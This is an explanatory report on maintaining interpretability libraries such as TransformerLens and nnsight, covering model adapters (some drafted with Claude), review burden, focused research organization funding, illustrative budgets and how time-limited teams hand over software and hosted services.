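Writing an adapter requires understanding Hugging Face's code. According to TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide*, contributors should be able to follow a model's calculation through PyTorch code and recognise, for example, which kind of normalisation it uses. Some model families need little new work. GLM-ASR, a speech-recognition model, has its parts in the same places as an audio model that the library already supported, so its adapter could reuse that model's map of parts unchanged.

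Some models differ in ways that are easy to miss. Many models encode word order by rotating pairs of numbers in the query and key vectors. Llama pairs each number in the first half of a vector with one in the second half, but Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 pairs adjacent numbers. When TransformerBridge recalculated ERNIE's attention with Llama's pairing, its logits differed from Hugging Face's by up to 13.6. Changing one token's logit by that much changes its odds against another token by a factor of about 800,000 (e^13.6). The developers found the error before merging the new adapter because they had compared it with the original model.

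Researchers can also keep an adapter in their own package. TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains how to add one without changing the library's source code. A laboratory with a private or unusual model doesn't have to wait for a maintainer, but it must test the adapter and repair it when either library changes.

#### What old names still cost

Version 3 introduced more regular names for hooks. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is now `blocks.0.hook_in`, though both names work. Short model names, such as "gpt2", also still work but produce a warning.

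Keeping one old name takes little work, but someone has to make sure it points to the right value in every model family, including hybrid models that combine attention with another mechanism and lack some of the usual parts. Contributors have already had to remove unused aliases from the adapters for those models. The project is also keeping HookedTransformer, so it has to maintain two ways to load a model until the next major version.

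Maintaining compatibility slows even small removals. Meyer marked one function and one parameter for removal in 2024, and both stayed until version 3.0, almost two years later. Larson expects the old hook names to last through the 3.x series and lists them as candidates for removal in 4.0.

Keeping old names doesn't help users who relied on a feature that was removed. TransformerBridge launched without four of the old loading options, including one for loading only a model's first few layers. The TransformerLens migration guide asked users who needed these options to file an issue describing their work, and said there was no firm deadline for moving to TransformerBridge. This gives users time, but the maintainers have a reason to keep the old system for as long as people still use it.

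### nnsight, with paid staff and faster changes

NDIF employs software engineers on a federal grant, so nnsight doesn't depend on one person's short-term funding. These engineers have been able to make large changes, replacing the intervention graph with code that runs alongside the model and, in version 0.5.16, changing how nnsight sends that code to the server. NDIF had published version 0.6.2 by April 2026 and released 0.8.4 on 23 November.

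All these version numbers start with zero, which under semantic versioning means the developers may still change anything at any time. TransformerLens, by contrast, comes with a promise that code written for 3.0 will work until 4.0. nnsight's changes fixed real problems, but some made extra work for users. For example, anyone who saved an experiment as a graph in 2024 would have to write it again.

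A remote service makes old versions harder to keep working. Someone with a local library can freeze the version of every package and reproduce a result years later. With NDIF, the package on the laptop has to send experiments by a method that the server software supports. When the operators change that method, they have to keep supporting the old one or ask everyone to upgrade.

NDIF's package page for nnsight 0.8.4 explains how to install and use the library but doesn't list what changed. It shows that NDIF supplied 24 ready-made builds for the release, covering six builds of Python on Windows, Linux and Mac computers. An automated process publishes them, so supporting a new Python version adds more testing than manual packaging.

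Whether a team is paid is not enough to explain whether its releases break users' code. nnsight is younger than TransformerLens and has a remote service to run, and both projects have had to follow the same changes at Hugging Face. A salary does give a developer time for a redesign, but a project with paid engineers could also spend part of that time on compatibility.

#### Who pays for routine work

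Grants for routine maintenance are hard to find. OpenRefine reported in March 2026 that available funding was increasingly unlikely to support its general developer post. Funders preferred technical work with a clear scope and defined milestones. The Sloan Foundation, a private funder of research, had also turned down OpenRefine's preliminary application.

The 2025 appeal for TransformerLens fitted that preference because it offered donors a new system and a beta within two months. Much of the job is answering bug reports and keeping up with changes to the Transformers library, but that work has no end point for a funder to check.

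EA Funds is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund, which will offer fast, early-stage funding for projects that may fail. That could suit someone starting a library better than a maintainer who wants a third year of ordinary support, although the new fund does cover technical AI safety.

### Adapters written with Claude

When version 3.0 came out, Larson was building a tool that would let Anthropic's Claude draft an adapter given the name of a Hugging Face architecture. Larson saw it as a first step towards automating the work.

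By about September 2026, contributors had merged instructions for coding agents, and then a pull request called "Architecture Gaps Fable Sweep", whose commits name Claude Fable 5 as a co-author. That one pull request added more than 35 adapters, a big increase given that version 3.0 had launched with 48 architectures.

The commits copied from TransformerLens include test scores for the new adapters. For many models, including LG's EXAONE 3.5 and a small ERNIE model, the adapter scored 100 in all three phases that compare the bridge with Hugging Face's model and with HookedTransformer. Several adapters matched Hugging Face's logits exactly.

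The work also exposed faults in code that people were already using:

- **Random results.** Dropout sets some values to zero at random during training, and a model should switch it off afterwards. Parts of TransformerBridge were permanently in training mode. With some models, the same prompt could therefore give different activations each time. The fault came to light because a small test model for ByteDance's Seed-OSS had dropout in its settings.
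- **A supported model that wouldn't load.** The adapter for MPT existed, and the project listed 11 MPT models as verified. But newer copies spell the architecture's name "Mpt" instead of "MPT", and TransformerBridge rejected them. The existing test had missed this because it built the model directly, without looking up the name.
- **A setting with no effect.** The code for one kind of attention read a setting for the rotation of queries and keys but never applied it. The correction also affected tests of DeepSeek V3.

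The dropout fault is a good argument for using agents in maintenance. A researcher who saw slightly different numbers on each run might have blamed the GPU. An agent that compares dozens of unfamiliar models with their originals has many more chances to encounter such a fault.

#### What small test models can't show

Many of the new adapters haven't run on the models that researchers want to study. The large versions of Qwen3.5, MiniMax M2 and GLM-4.7-Flash, among others, have a status of 0 in the project's list, with a note that they need testing on bigger hardware. The developers tested those adapters on tiny models with the same structure, often with random parameters.

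Meyer suggested this approach in 2024 because even the smallest Llama was too big for routine tests. It is a sensible way to check that names refer to the right parts of a model. A random model produces gibberish anyway, so its readability score is of little use. A tiny StarCoder2 model scored 35.3 in the readability phase and 100 in the other three.

The test models also have faults. A public miniature version of Llama 4 contained uninitialised values, so even Hugging Face's code couldn't run it properly. The developers had to replace those values in a local copy before they could test the adapter.

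Tests on a model with random parameters can miss problems that affect the trained model. The tokenizer for Qwen2.5-VL, which handles text and images, has no beginning-of-text token, so TransformerBridge started each prompt with a different marker, one that normally ends a turn in a chat. The trained three-billion-parameter model then produced no text, as if the conversation were over, until the developers turned the marker off. A model with random parameters can't reveal this problem because it has never learned what the marker means.

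If nobody has tested a new adapter on the full model, one comparison with Hugging Face's activations takes little work compared with the harm a wrong paper would do.

#### Instructions for users' agents

nnsight uses coding agents in a different way. NDIF supplies add-on instructions for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, as well as a file that directs an agent to the right page for each task. These help the people who write experiments with nnsight, not only its developers.

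An interface that changes often needs this kind of help. An agent may have learned nnsight from papers and notebooks written for older versions, and it will write old-style code unless someone gives it the current rules. NDIF gives no figures for how much the instructions reduce mistakes. A fair test would have the same agent write 50 experiments with and without the instructions, and count how many run and return the right activations.

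### When review can't keep up

An agent can write an adapter faster than a person can check one. If a maintainer needs two hours to review each adapter, reviewing 35 would take 70 hours, nearly two working weeks, and the large models would still need testing.

A smaller contribution, which lets JacobianLens load saved files, shows what a reviewer can catch. Its commits name Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a co-author. The first version looked for a count named `n_prompts`, but real files call it `n_done`. The code would have treated the missing count as zero and rejected the files. It also required another entry that real files don't contain. The contributor made three rounds of changes after Larson's reviews, and in the last one rewrote a test to use the real file format.

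That test matters more than the wrong name. An agent that misunderstands a format can make the same mistake in both the code and its tests, so all the tests pass. The reviewer has to check the code against something outside it, such as a file from another program or Hugging Face's own output.

When the queue of AI-written code grows, a volunteer project can't require its contributors to spend more time on review, as a company can with its staff. It therefore risks ending up with a long list of supported models that few people use and nobody has fully tested.

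Agents can also leave work in places where other maintainers can't find it. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* shows the base code that all adapters share. A comment there mentions a plan to extend the main verification suite to Mamba-type models, but the plan is in a Claude folder in somebody's home directory, so anyone without access to that computer has to work it out again. According to the same page, automatic tests run only 68% of the file's lines.

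These are reasons for maintainers to change how they use agents. Without agents, the old backlog of missing models would return. An agent can draft the adapter, run the comparisons and keep its plans in the public repository. Maintainers can then spend their limited review time on the reference values, on full-size models that people have requested, and on shared code, where one mistake affects every model family.

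## Choosing what a time-limited team should build and how it hands over

Maintainers busy with bug reports and support for new model families rarely get an uninterrupted year for a larger project. A team with fixed-term funding can get one, but it has to know who will maintain the result before it chooses what to build.

### Focused research organizations

The most developed version of such a team is the focused research organization, or FRO. *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (Rodriques and Marblestone, 2020) proposed that the U.S. government fund 16 of them. Each would be independent of universities, run like a start-up, and produce one tool, dataset or process that a whole field needed but no company could quickly profit from. Each would receive $25–75 million over a fixed term of five to seven years, renewable only in exceptional cases, if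 the extension promised as much impact as the original investment.

Philanthropists took up the idea first. In 2021 Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up and oversees FROs. According to its *About FROs*, FROs start with $20–50 million, employ 10 to 30 or more people and run for three to seven years. British FROs can be smaller. In its *Call for Focused Research Organizations*, Convergent Research asks applicants to consider a budget of £10–14 million.

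In the proposal, Rodriques and Marblestone expected some FROs to lead to new companies or larger public projects, and others to lead to facilities that would host and maintain their tools. Convergent's leaders write in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Issues in Science and Technology) that they urge every team to plan from the start for a long-term home, such as a permanent foundation, a publicly funded body or a company.

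#### What has happened to their tools so far

Few FROs have reached that point. Marblestone said in *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, a Federation of American Scientists interview, that a small number had become new nonprofits and that the first major commercial spin-outs would follow soon. Convergent Research's *Ecosystem* lists ten FROs and marks none as closed. This record is too short to show whether a tool survives after its builders leave.

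Some FROs look for other work. Cultivarium, which makes tools for studying unusual microbes, has joined a British programme that prepares research organisations to work as contractors for the government funder ARIA, according to the newsletter Watertown Bio. FreakTakes' *The BBN Fund* describes research contractors as funded mainly by contracts and applied grants, whereas an FRO raises a large sum at the start. Contracts can keep a team together, but clients pay for the new work they want, so someone still has to find money to maintain a free tool.

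Lean FRO is the closest comparison for interpretability because it makes open-source software. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. Lean FRO's *Mission* (2023) announced a five-year plan, which would run to 2028, to make the language self-sustaining. *Report from the FRO* (Breitner, 2025) lists two $5 million gifts that arrived in July 2025 from Alex Gerko, the founder of XTX Markets. One was for the FRO, and the other was to start a separate initiative for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

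In its fourth year, Lean FRO is still adding to its plans. Its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 includes a code formatter, a way to call Lean from Python and better tools for AI agents, but it doesn't mention a handover. Lean has attracted more users and donors, and the users keep asking for more. Demand for a successful interpretability library would probably grow in the same way and be highest just as the original funding ran out.

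### How well interpretability software fits

Much of the work in the previous sections has a clear engineering goal, such as an adapter that reproduces Hugging Face's activations within a set tolerance. Such work also earns little academic credit. Convergent Research tells applicants that a project may need a focused research organization (FRO) if it involves hiring many engineers at industry wages or doing a lot of unpublishable work, both of which are hard in a university laboratory. A test suite for 50 model families would easily meet the second condition.

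A new library is a weaker reason to start a focused research organization (FRO), because universities can already build libraries, as Northeastern did with nnsight. Convergent advises against starting an FRO for something an existing institution can do, and by that rule most interpretability libraries don't need an FRO. The argument that academia rewards the work too little is much stronger for tests, migrations and repairs than for new libraries.

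Unlike the datasets that some FROs produce, a finished software library needs continued maintenance to stay useful. One FRO has released a large map of which drugs act on which biological targets, and those measurements would still be correct if the FRO closed tomorrow. But a library that reads Llama's activations can stop working after its developers leave, because Hugging Face's code keeps changing.

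A time-limited team is still possible, but this affects which project it should take on. A team of six engineers working for two years would also be much smaller than a normal FRO. Setting up a new nonprofit would take time away from the software, so the team would do better inside an existing project or research institute.

A time-limited team would also need a way to change its plans. Convergent's leaders first modelled milestones on those of DARPA, the U.S. defence research agency, with numerical targets set years ahead. They found that teams couldn't forecast the right targets that far in advance, and now recommend go/no-go points and revising short-term goals several times a year. Lean FRO has switched from yearly to six-month roadmaps for a similar reason. Its users keep asking for a debugger, but it has decided not to invest in one now because AI agents are already good at finding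 bugs.

An interpretability team could easily spend its second year building a convenience feature that AI agents made unnecessary during the first, so it should decide every six months whether each planned deliverable is still worth finishing. But it shouldn't loosen its definition of "finished" when a deadline approaches, because users will depend on the deliverables meeting that definition after the team has gone.

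### Six things a team could build

To judge whether a team can finish something, it helps to imagine that nobody maintains it for a year after the end date. Some deliverables would still be useful, but a hosted service would probably have stopped working. The table gives an acceptance test for each candidate that someone outside the team could carry out. The yearly figures are rough estimates of one engineer's time.

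| Deliverable | Acceptance test | Work left each year | Plausible owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file format for experiments | Two independently written libraries read the same 20 files and get the same results | 2–4 weeks | The maintainers of both libraries |
| A test suite | It catches at least 95 of 100 planted faults and runs in another project's automatic checks | 4–8 weeks | A library that already uses it |
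| A speed improvement to an inference engine | The engine includes it in a release, with a test that fails if it breaks | 1–4 weeks | The engine's maintainers |
| A migration | Every experiment on an agreed list gives the expected result, and the project has removed the old system | The project's usual upkeep, preferably less than before | The project's current maintainer |
| A new library | Ten outsiders reproduce a published experiment using only the documentation | 6–12 months | A named and paid maintainer |
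| A hosted service | People who didn't build it keep it running for 90 days | About four full-time jobs, plus hardware | A supercomputer centre or university |

#### A format that two libraries accept

A shared format would let a researcher publish an experiment as a file that other people could run with a different library. For the John and Mary patch, the file would have to record the exact model version, the tokens of both prompts, the layer and position, the direction of copying and the measurement. It would also have to record the numerical precision and whether the library had folded the normalisation into the weights.

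Writing the specification is easier than getting libraries to support it. nnsight's intervention graph was a format of this kind, and its developers dropped it for ordinary Python. A format made for simple patches will always exclude some of what people can do in code. The team should therefore cover only a narrow set of common experiments, and should not call the format finished until two libraries have released support for it. If only the team's own library can read the files, the format will probably fall out of use when that library does.

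#### Tests that stay correct

A test suite ages better than most software because a released model's parameters don't change. The correct activations for Llama 3.1 8B on a given prompt will be the same in 2031 as they are now, apart from small differences in rounding. Saving the output of all 32 layers for a 14-token prompt takes

14 × 32 × 4,096 × 4 bytes ≈ 7.3 megabytes

at 32-bit precision. Ten such prompts for each of 100 models of that size would take up about 7 gigabytes, which is cheap to store in several places.

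The team would also have to check that its test suite catches faults, which it could do by deliberately breaking working adapters. For example, it could pair the wrong numbers when encoding word order, leave dropout switched on or return attention heads in the wrong order. These faults would leave the shapes of the activations unchanged. If the suite misses many of the deliberate faults, adding more prompts won't necessarily help, and the team needs a different kind of check.

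Someone still has to add new model families and update the code that loads the old ones. Even if nobody does, the existing reference values stay useful, and a coding agent can use them to check a library written later.

#### Code that an engine's maintainers want

A fast way to save activations in vLLM could help more people than another library, and if vLLM's maintainers accepted it, they would test it along with the rest of the engine. But they might refuse it, and the team would then have to update a separate plugin whenever the engine changed. That could increase the yearly work from the few weeks given in the table to several months.

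The team could find this out in the first month by asking the maintainers which extension points they would accept and submitting one small change. vLLM's built-in extraction of hidden states is a good precedent, but a feature that only interpretability researchers want will be harder to get accepted.

#### The last tenth of a migration

TransformerBridge seemed a good project for a time-limited team because it already had a proof of concept, users and a maintainer. The appeal on Manifund included a promise of a final release once the developers had tested all "reasonable use cases". People can disagree for a long time about which use cases are reasonable, and the last tenth of the use cases delayed the official version.

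A list agreed at the start would have made progress easier to judge. It might have contained 200 notebooks, functions and published experiments, with the expected result for each and whether the new system had to support it. Donors could then have seen that, say, 180 worked and decided whether the other 20 were worth several more months.

The TransformerLens migration still isn't finished by the test in the table, because HookedTransformer remains in the library. A team planning a migration should allow time to remove the old code as well as to write its replacement.

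#### New libraries and services

A new library can be a bad project for a team that is about to disband, even if it is finished on time. Its first users will find bugs that the developers didn't anticipate, and no existing group has agreed to fix them. The team should recruit a future maintainer during the first year and treat the lack of one as a reason to stop. A remote-access service also needs an operator that has signed an agreement to run it, because users can't run the service on their own laptops.

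For a team with no successor arranged, the test suite is the safest choice, followed by a change that an engine's maintainers have already said they want. A migration is a good choice if the project's maintainer asks for it. A new library that offers only convenience wouldn't justify giving someone else a full-time job maintaining it.

### An illustrative budget

Suppose an engineer costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. Six engineers spend two years building either a library or the software for a service. After that, one maintainer looks after the library, or four staff run the service on one rented node. These round numbers are illustrative.

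| Stage | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building either one | 6 × 2 × $250,000 | $3.00 million |
| Maintaining the library for five years | 5 × $250,000 | $1.25 million |
| Running the service for five years | 5 × (4 × $250,000 + $210,000) | $6.05 million |

The library costs $4.25 million in total, of which 29% is upkeep. The service costs $9.05 million, of which 67% is running costs. A funder who pays only for the build therefore covers most of the library's cost but only a third of the service's. The service's running costs exceed its build cost after about two and a half years, while the library's maintainer would take 12 years to cost as much as the build.

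A test suite that needed six weeks of work a year would cost only about $144,000 to maintain for five years at the same salary.

#### What would change the ranking

Salaries make up 83% of the service's running cost, so the number of staff matters more than the price of the node. In the next table, one or two assumptions change at a time and the build cost stays at $3 million.

| Assumption | Running the service for five years | Compared with the build |
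|---|---|---|
| Original example | $6.05 million | 2.0 times |
| A supercomputer centre supplies the node | $5.00 million | 1.7 times |
| The node costs $570,000 a year | $7.85 million | 2.6 times |
| Two staff instead of four | $3.55 million | 1.2 times |
| One member of staff, and a centre supplies the node | $1.25 million | 0.4 times |

Running the service for five years is cheaper than building it only if the yearly budget is below $600,000. A node takes $210,000 of that, leaving $390,000, enough for about one and a half people. The example's node price, about $3 per GPU-hour, is also optimistic. At CoreWeave's on-demand price, almost nothing would be left for staff.

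The last row shows the most promising way to change the ranking. If a centre already runs an inference service, with its own machines, accounts and help desk, an interpretability team might need to pay for only one specialist. The service would then cost no more to run than the library. It would probably offer a fixed set of operations, because running researchers' own code safely takes more work.

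Coding agents don't necessarily make a service easier to afford, because upkeep would take a larger share of the budget even though the total would fall. If agents halved the number of people needed for every job, building the service would cost $1.5 million and running it would cost $3.55 million, or 2.4 times as much. The ratio rises because the rent stays the same. If agents sped up only the building, running the service would cost four times as much as building it.

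The cheapest option may still be the wrong one. If 200 researchers used the service, it would cost $6,050 per person each year, about the same as 15 six-hour rentals of an eight-GPU node at the price in the earlier example. The service is good value only if each researcher would otherwise rent a node at least that often.

Sometimes a funder has only $3 million for both building and upkeep, which pays for 12 engineer-years in this example. Reserving five of those for a maintainer leaves seven for building the library, so the team has to shrink from six people to three or four. For a service, four engineers could spend one year on the software, and the remaining $2 million would run it for about 20 months. A library with fewer features is a reasonable compromise, but a service that closes in its second year would be hard to justify unless the funder wanted a pilot.

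### Handing over

#### A second maintainer and the money to pay them

The best time to bring in a new maintainer is while the original developers are still working on the project. During the team's last six months, the new maintainer should publish a release, add a model family and fix a serious bug, while the original developers only answer questions. If the new maintainer gets stuck, the team still has time to improve the code or the instructions. TransformerLens had a similar overlap when it last changed maintainers.

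Leaving the handover until the final month is risky because the staff of a temporary organisation have to look for other jobs, and the person who understands the least documented part of the software may be the first to leave. A team can reduce this risk by paying a bonus for staying until the end, or by having at least two people work on every important part.

The successor also needs a salary. The simplest method is to set the money aside at the start, in an account the building team can't spend from. A permanent endowment is much more expensive. If it could safely pay out 4% of its value each year, a single maintainer at $250,000 would need an endowment of $6.25 million, and the service in the example would need about $30 million, which is as large as the whole starting budget of many FROs.

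OpenRefine had no such reserve when its main grant ended in December 2025, and the contract of the developer paid from that grant ended two months later. The project then planned for a budget of about $50,000 a year, with $30,000 for a managing director and $20,000 for community support, including small payments for technical tasks. A $25,000 donation is helping to keep it going through 2026, but it has no money for a general developer unless it wins another grant.

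One project can't show how long grant-funded research software usually lasts. Funders could use their own records to list every software grant that ended five years ago, then try to install each tool, run its first tutorial, and check when somebody last fixed a bug. The results would help them decide how much to reserve better than a promise of sustainability in a grant application does.

#### Merging into a larger project

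A tool that joins a larger project doesn't need its own releases, website or help channel. nnterp, which already builds on nnsight, would be an obvious candidate. If NDIF took it over, the same people could update both when Hugging Face changed its code. But the new owner has to divide its time between the merged tool and its other work, and may remove the tool if few people use it.

When a time-limited team merges its code into a larger project, the handover is complete once someone from that project, other than the original contributor, has fixed a bug in the code. Until then, the project may not have anyone who understands it. The team should therefore merge its work months before it disbands and leave the final months for reviews and fixes.

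#### Moving a service to a permanent host

A university can host a service for decades, but the service may still need another handover. The physicist Paul Ginsparg launched the preprint server arXiv in 1991, and Cornell University has hosted it since 2001. NISO (2026) reported in March that arXiv would become an independent nonprofit on 1 July. Cornell and the Simons Foundation, another long-standing supporter, had already started looking for a chief executive and a board.

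The National Science Data Fabric shows how a U.S. pilot can get money to become a permanent service. It connects researchers to scientific data held at laboratories, computing centres and universities, so they don't have to move huge files. NSF's *Transitioning the National Science Data Fabric Pilot into a National Operational Cyberinfrastructure* describes a $9 million award to the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, to turn the pilot into an operational service. The award runs from September 2026 to August 2029.

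The award is encouraging for NDIF, whose own grant ends in 2028. NSF has already committed the full amount. The award also shows that operating a service remains expensive after the research stage, since NSF is paying as much for three years of this transition as for four years of NDIF. But the project has only just begun, so it's too early to know whether the service will keep running after its second end date in 2029.

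A supercomputer centre is a natural host for an interpretability service, and NDIF already runs on NCSA's machines. The centre might not want to take over nnsight, which changes often and needs maintainers who understand interpretability. The centre could instead run the hardware and accounts while a university or nonprofit maintains the library. They would need a written agreement on who investigates when an experiment returns the wrong activation, because either could be at fault.

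The trial period should come before the builders leave. For 90 days, the centre's staff would handle every outage and upgrade without the original team's passwords or private notes. They would also rebuild the service from its public code on an empty machine. The trial would show the centre how much staff time the service takes, and would probably reveal some missing instructions.

#### Closing a service on a known date

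Petals' public network relies on people sharing their GPUs, according to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, so it had no large rental bill to hand over. By the end of January 2025, the project had gone almost 17 months without a new release and had 88 open issues, according to RepositoryStats' *bigscience-workshop / petals*.

The Petals network may still be running despite the lack of new releases, since volunteers can keep using old software. But a researcher who needs a large model for a six-month study can't rely on volunteers who may switch off their computers at any time. Groups can instead use the software to set up a private network, if they have enough GPUs between them.

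The company Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024 as an interface through which researchers could find and change features, the patterns that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a model's activations. It hosted Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. API Evangelist's *Goodfire* reports that the company is now consolidating this work into a broader platform called Silico. This shows that a company can change direction within two years of launching a research service, but not whether experiments written for the original interface still run.

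Other people's software can depend on such a service too. Socket's *ember-inspect* describes a package that connects Ember to Inspect AI, a framework for testing models. Its example code stops immediately if the user has no Goodfire key. Anyone can keep a copy of the package, but its main function requires Goodfire's servers. Goodfire also promised at the launch to release the sparse autoencoders behind Ember. With published autoencoders, researchers can rebuild some of their experiments on other machines, which they can't do with an interface alone.

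An operator that expects to close a service should announce the date at least six months ahead, so that students can finish their projects. It should stop accepting new long-term users at the same time. Before the last day, it should:

- publish a final version of the server that people can install themselves
- record the exact model files and software versions it used
- let users download their saved results
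- publish reference activations, so that people can check a replacement.

In the illustrative budget, keeping two staff and the node for a three-month wind-down would cost about $178,000. The funder should reserve that money from the beginning. If the team looks for it only after failing to win another grant, it may have to dismiss the people who know how to close the service properly.
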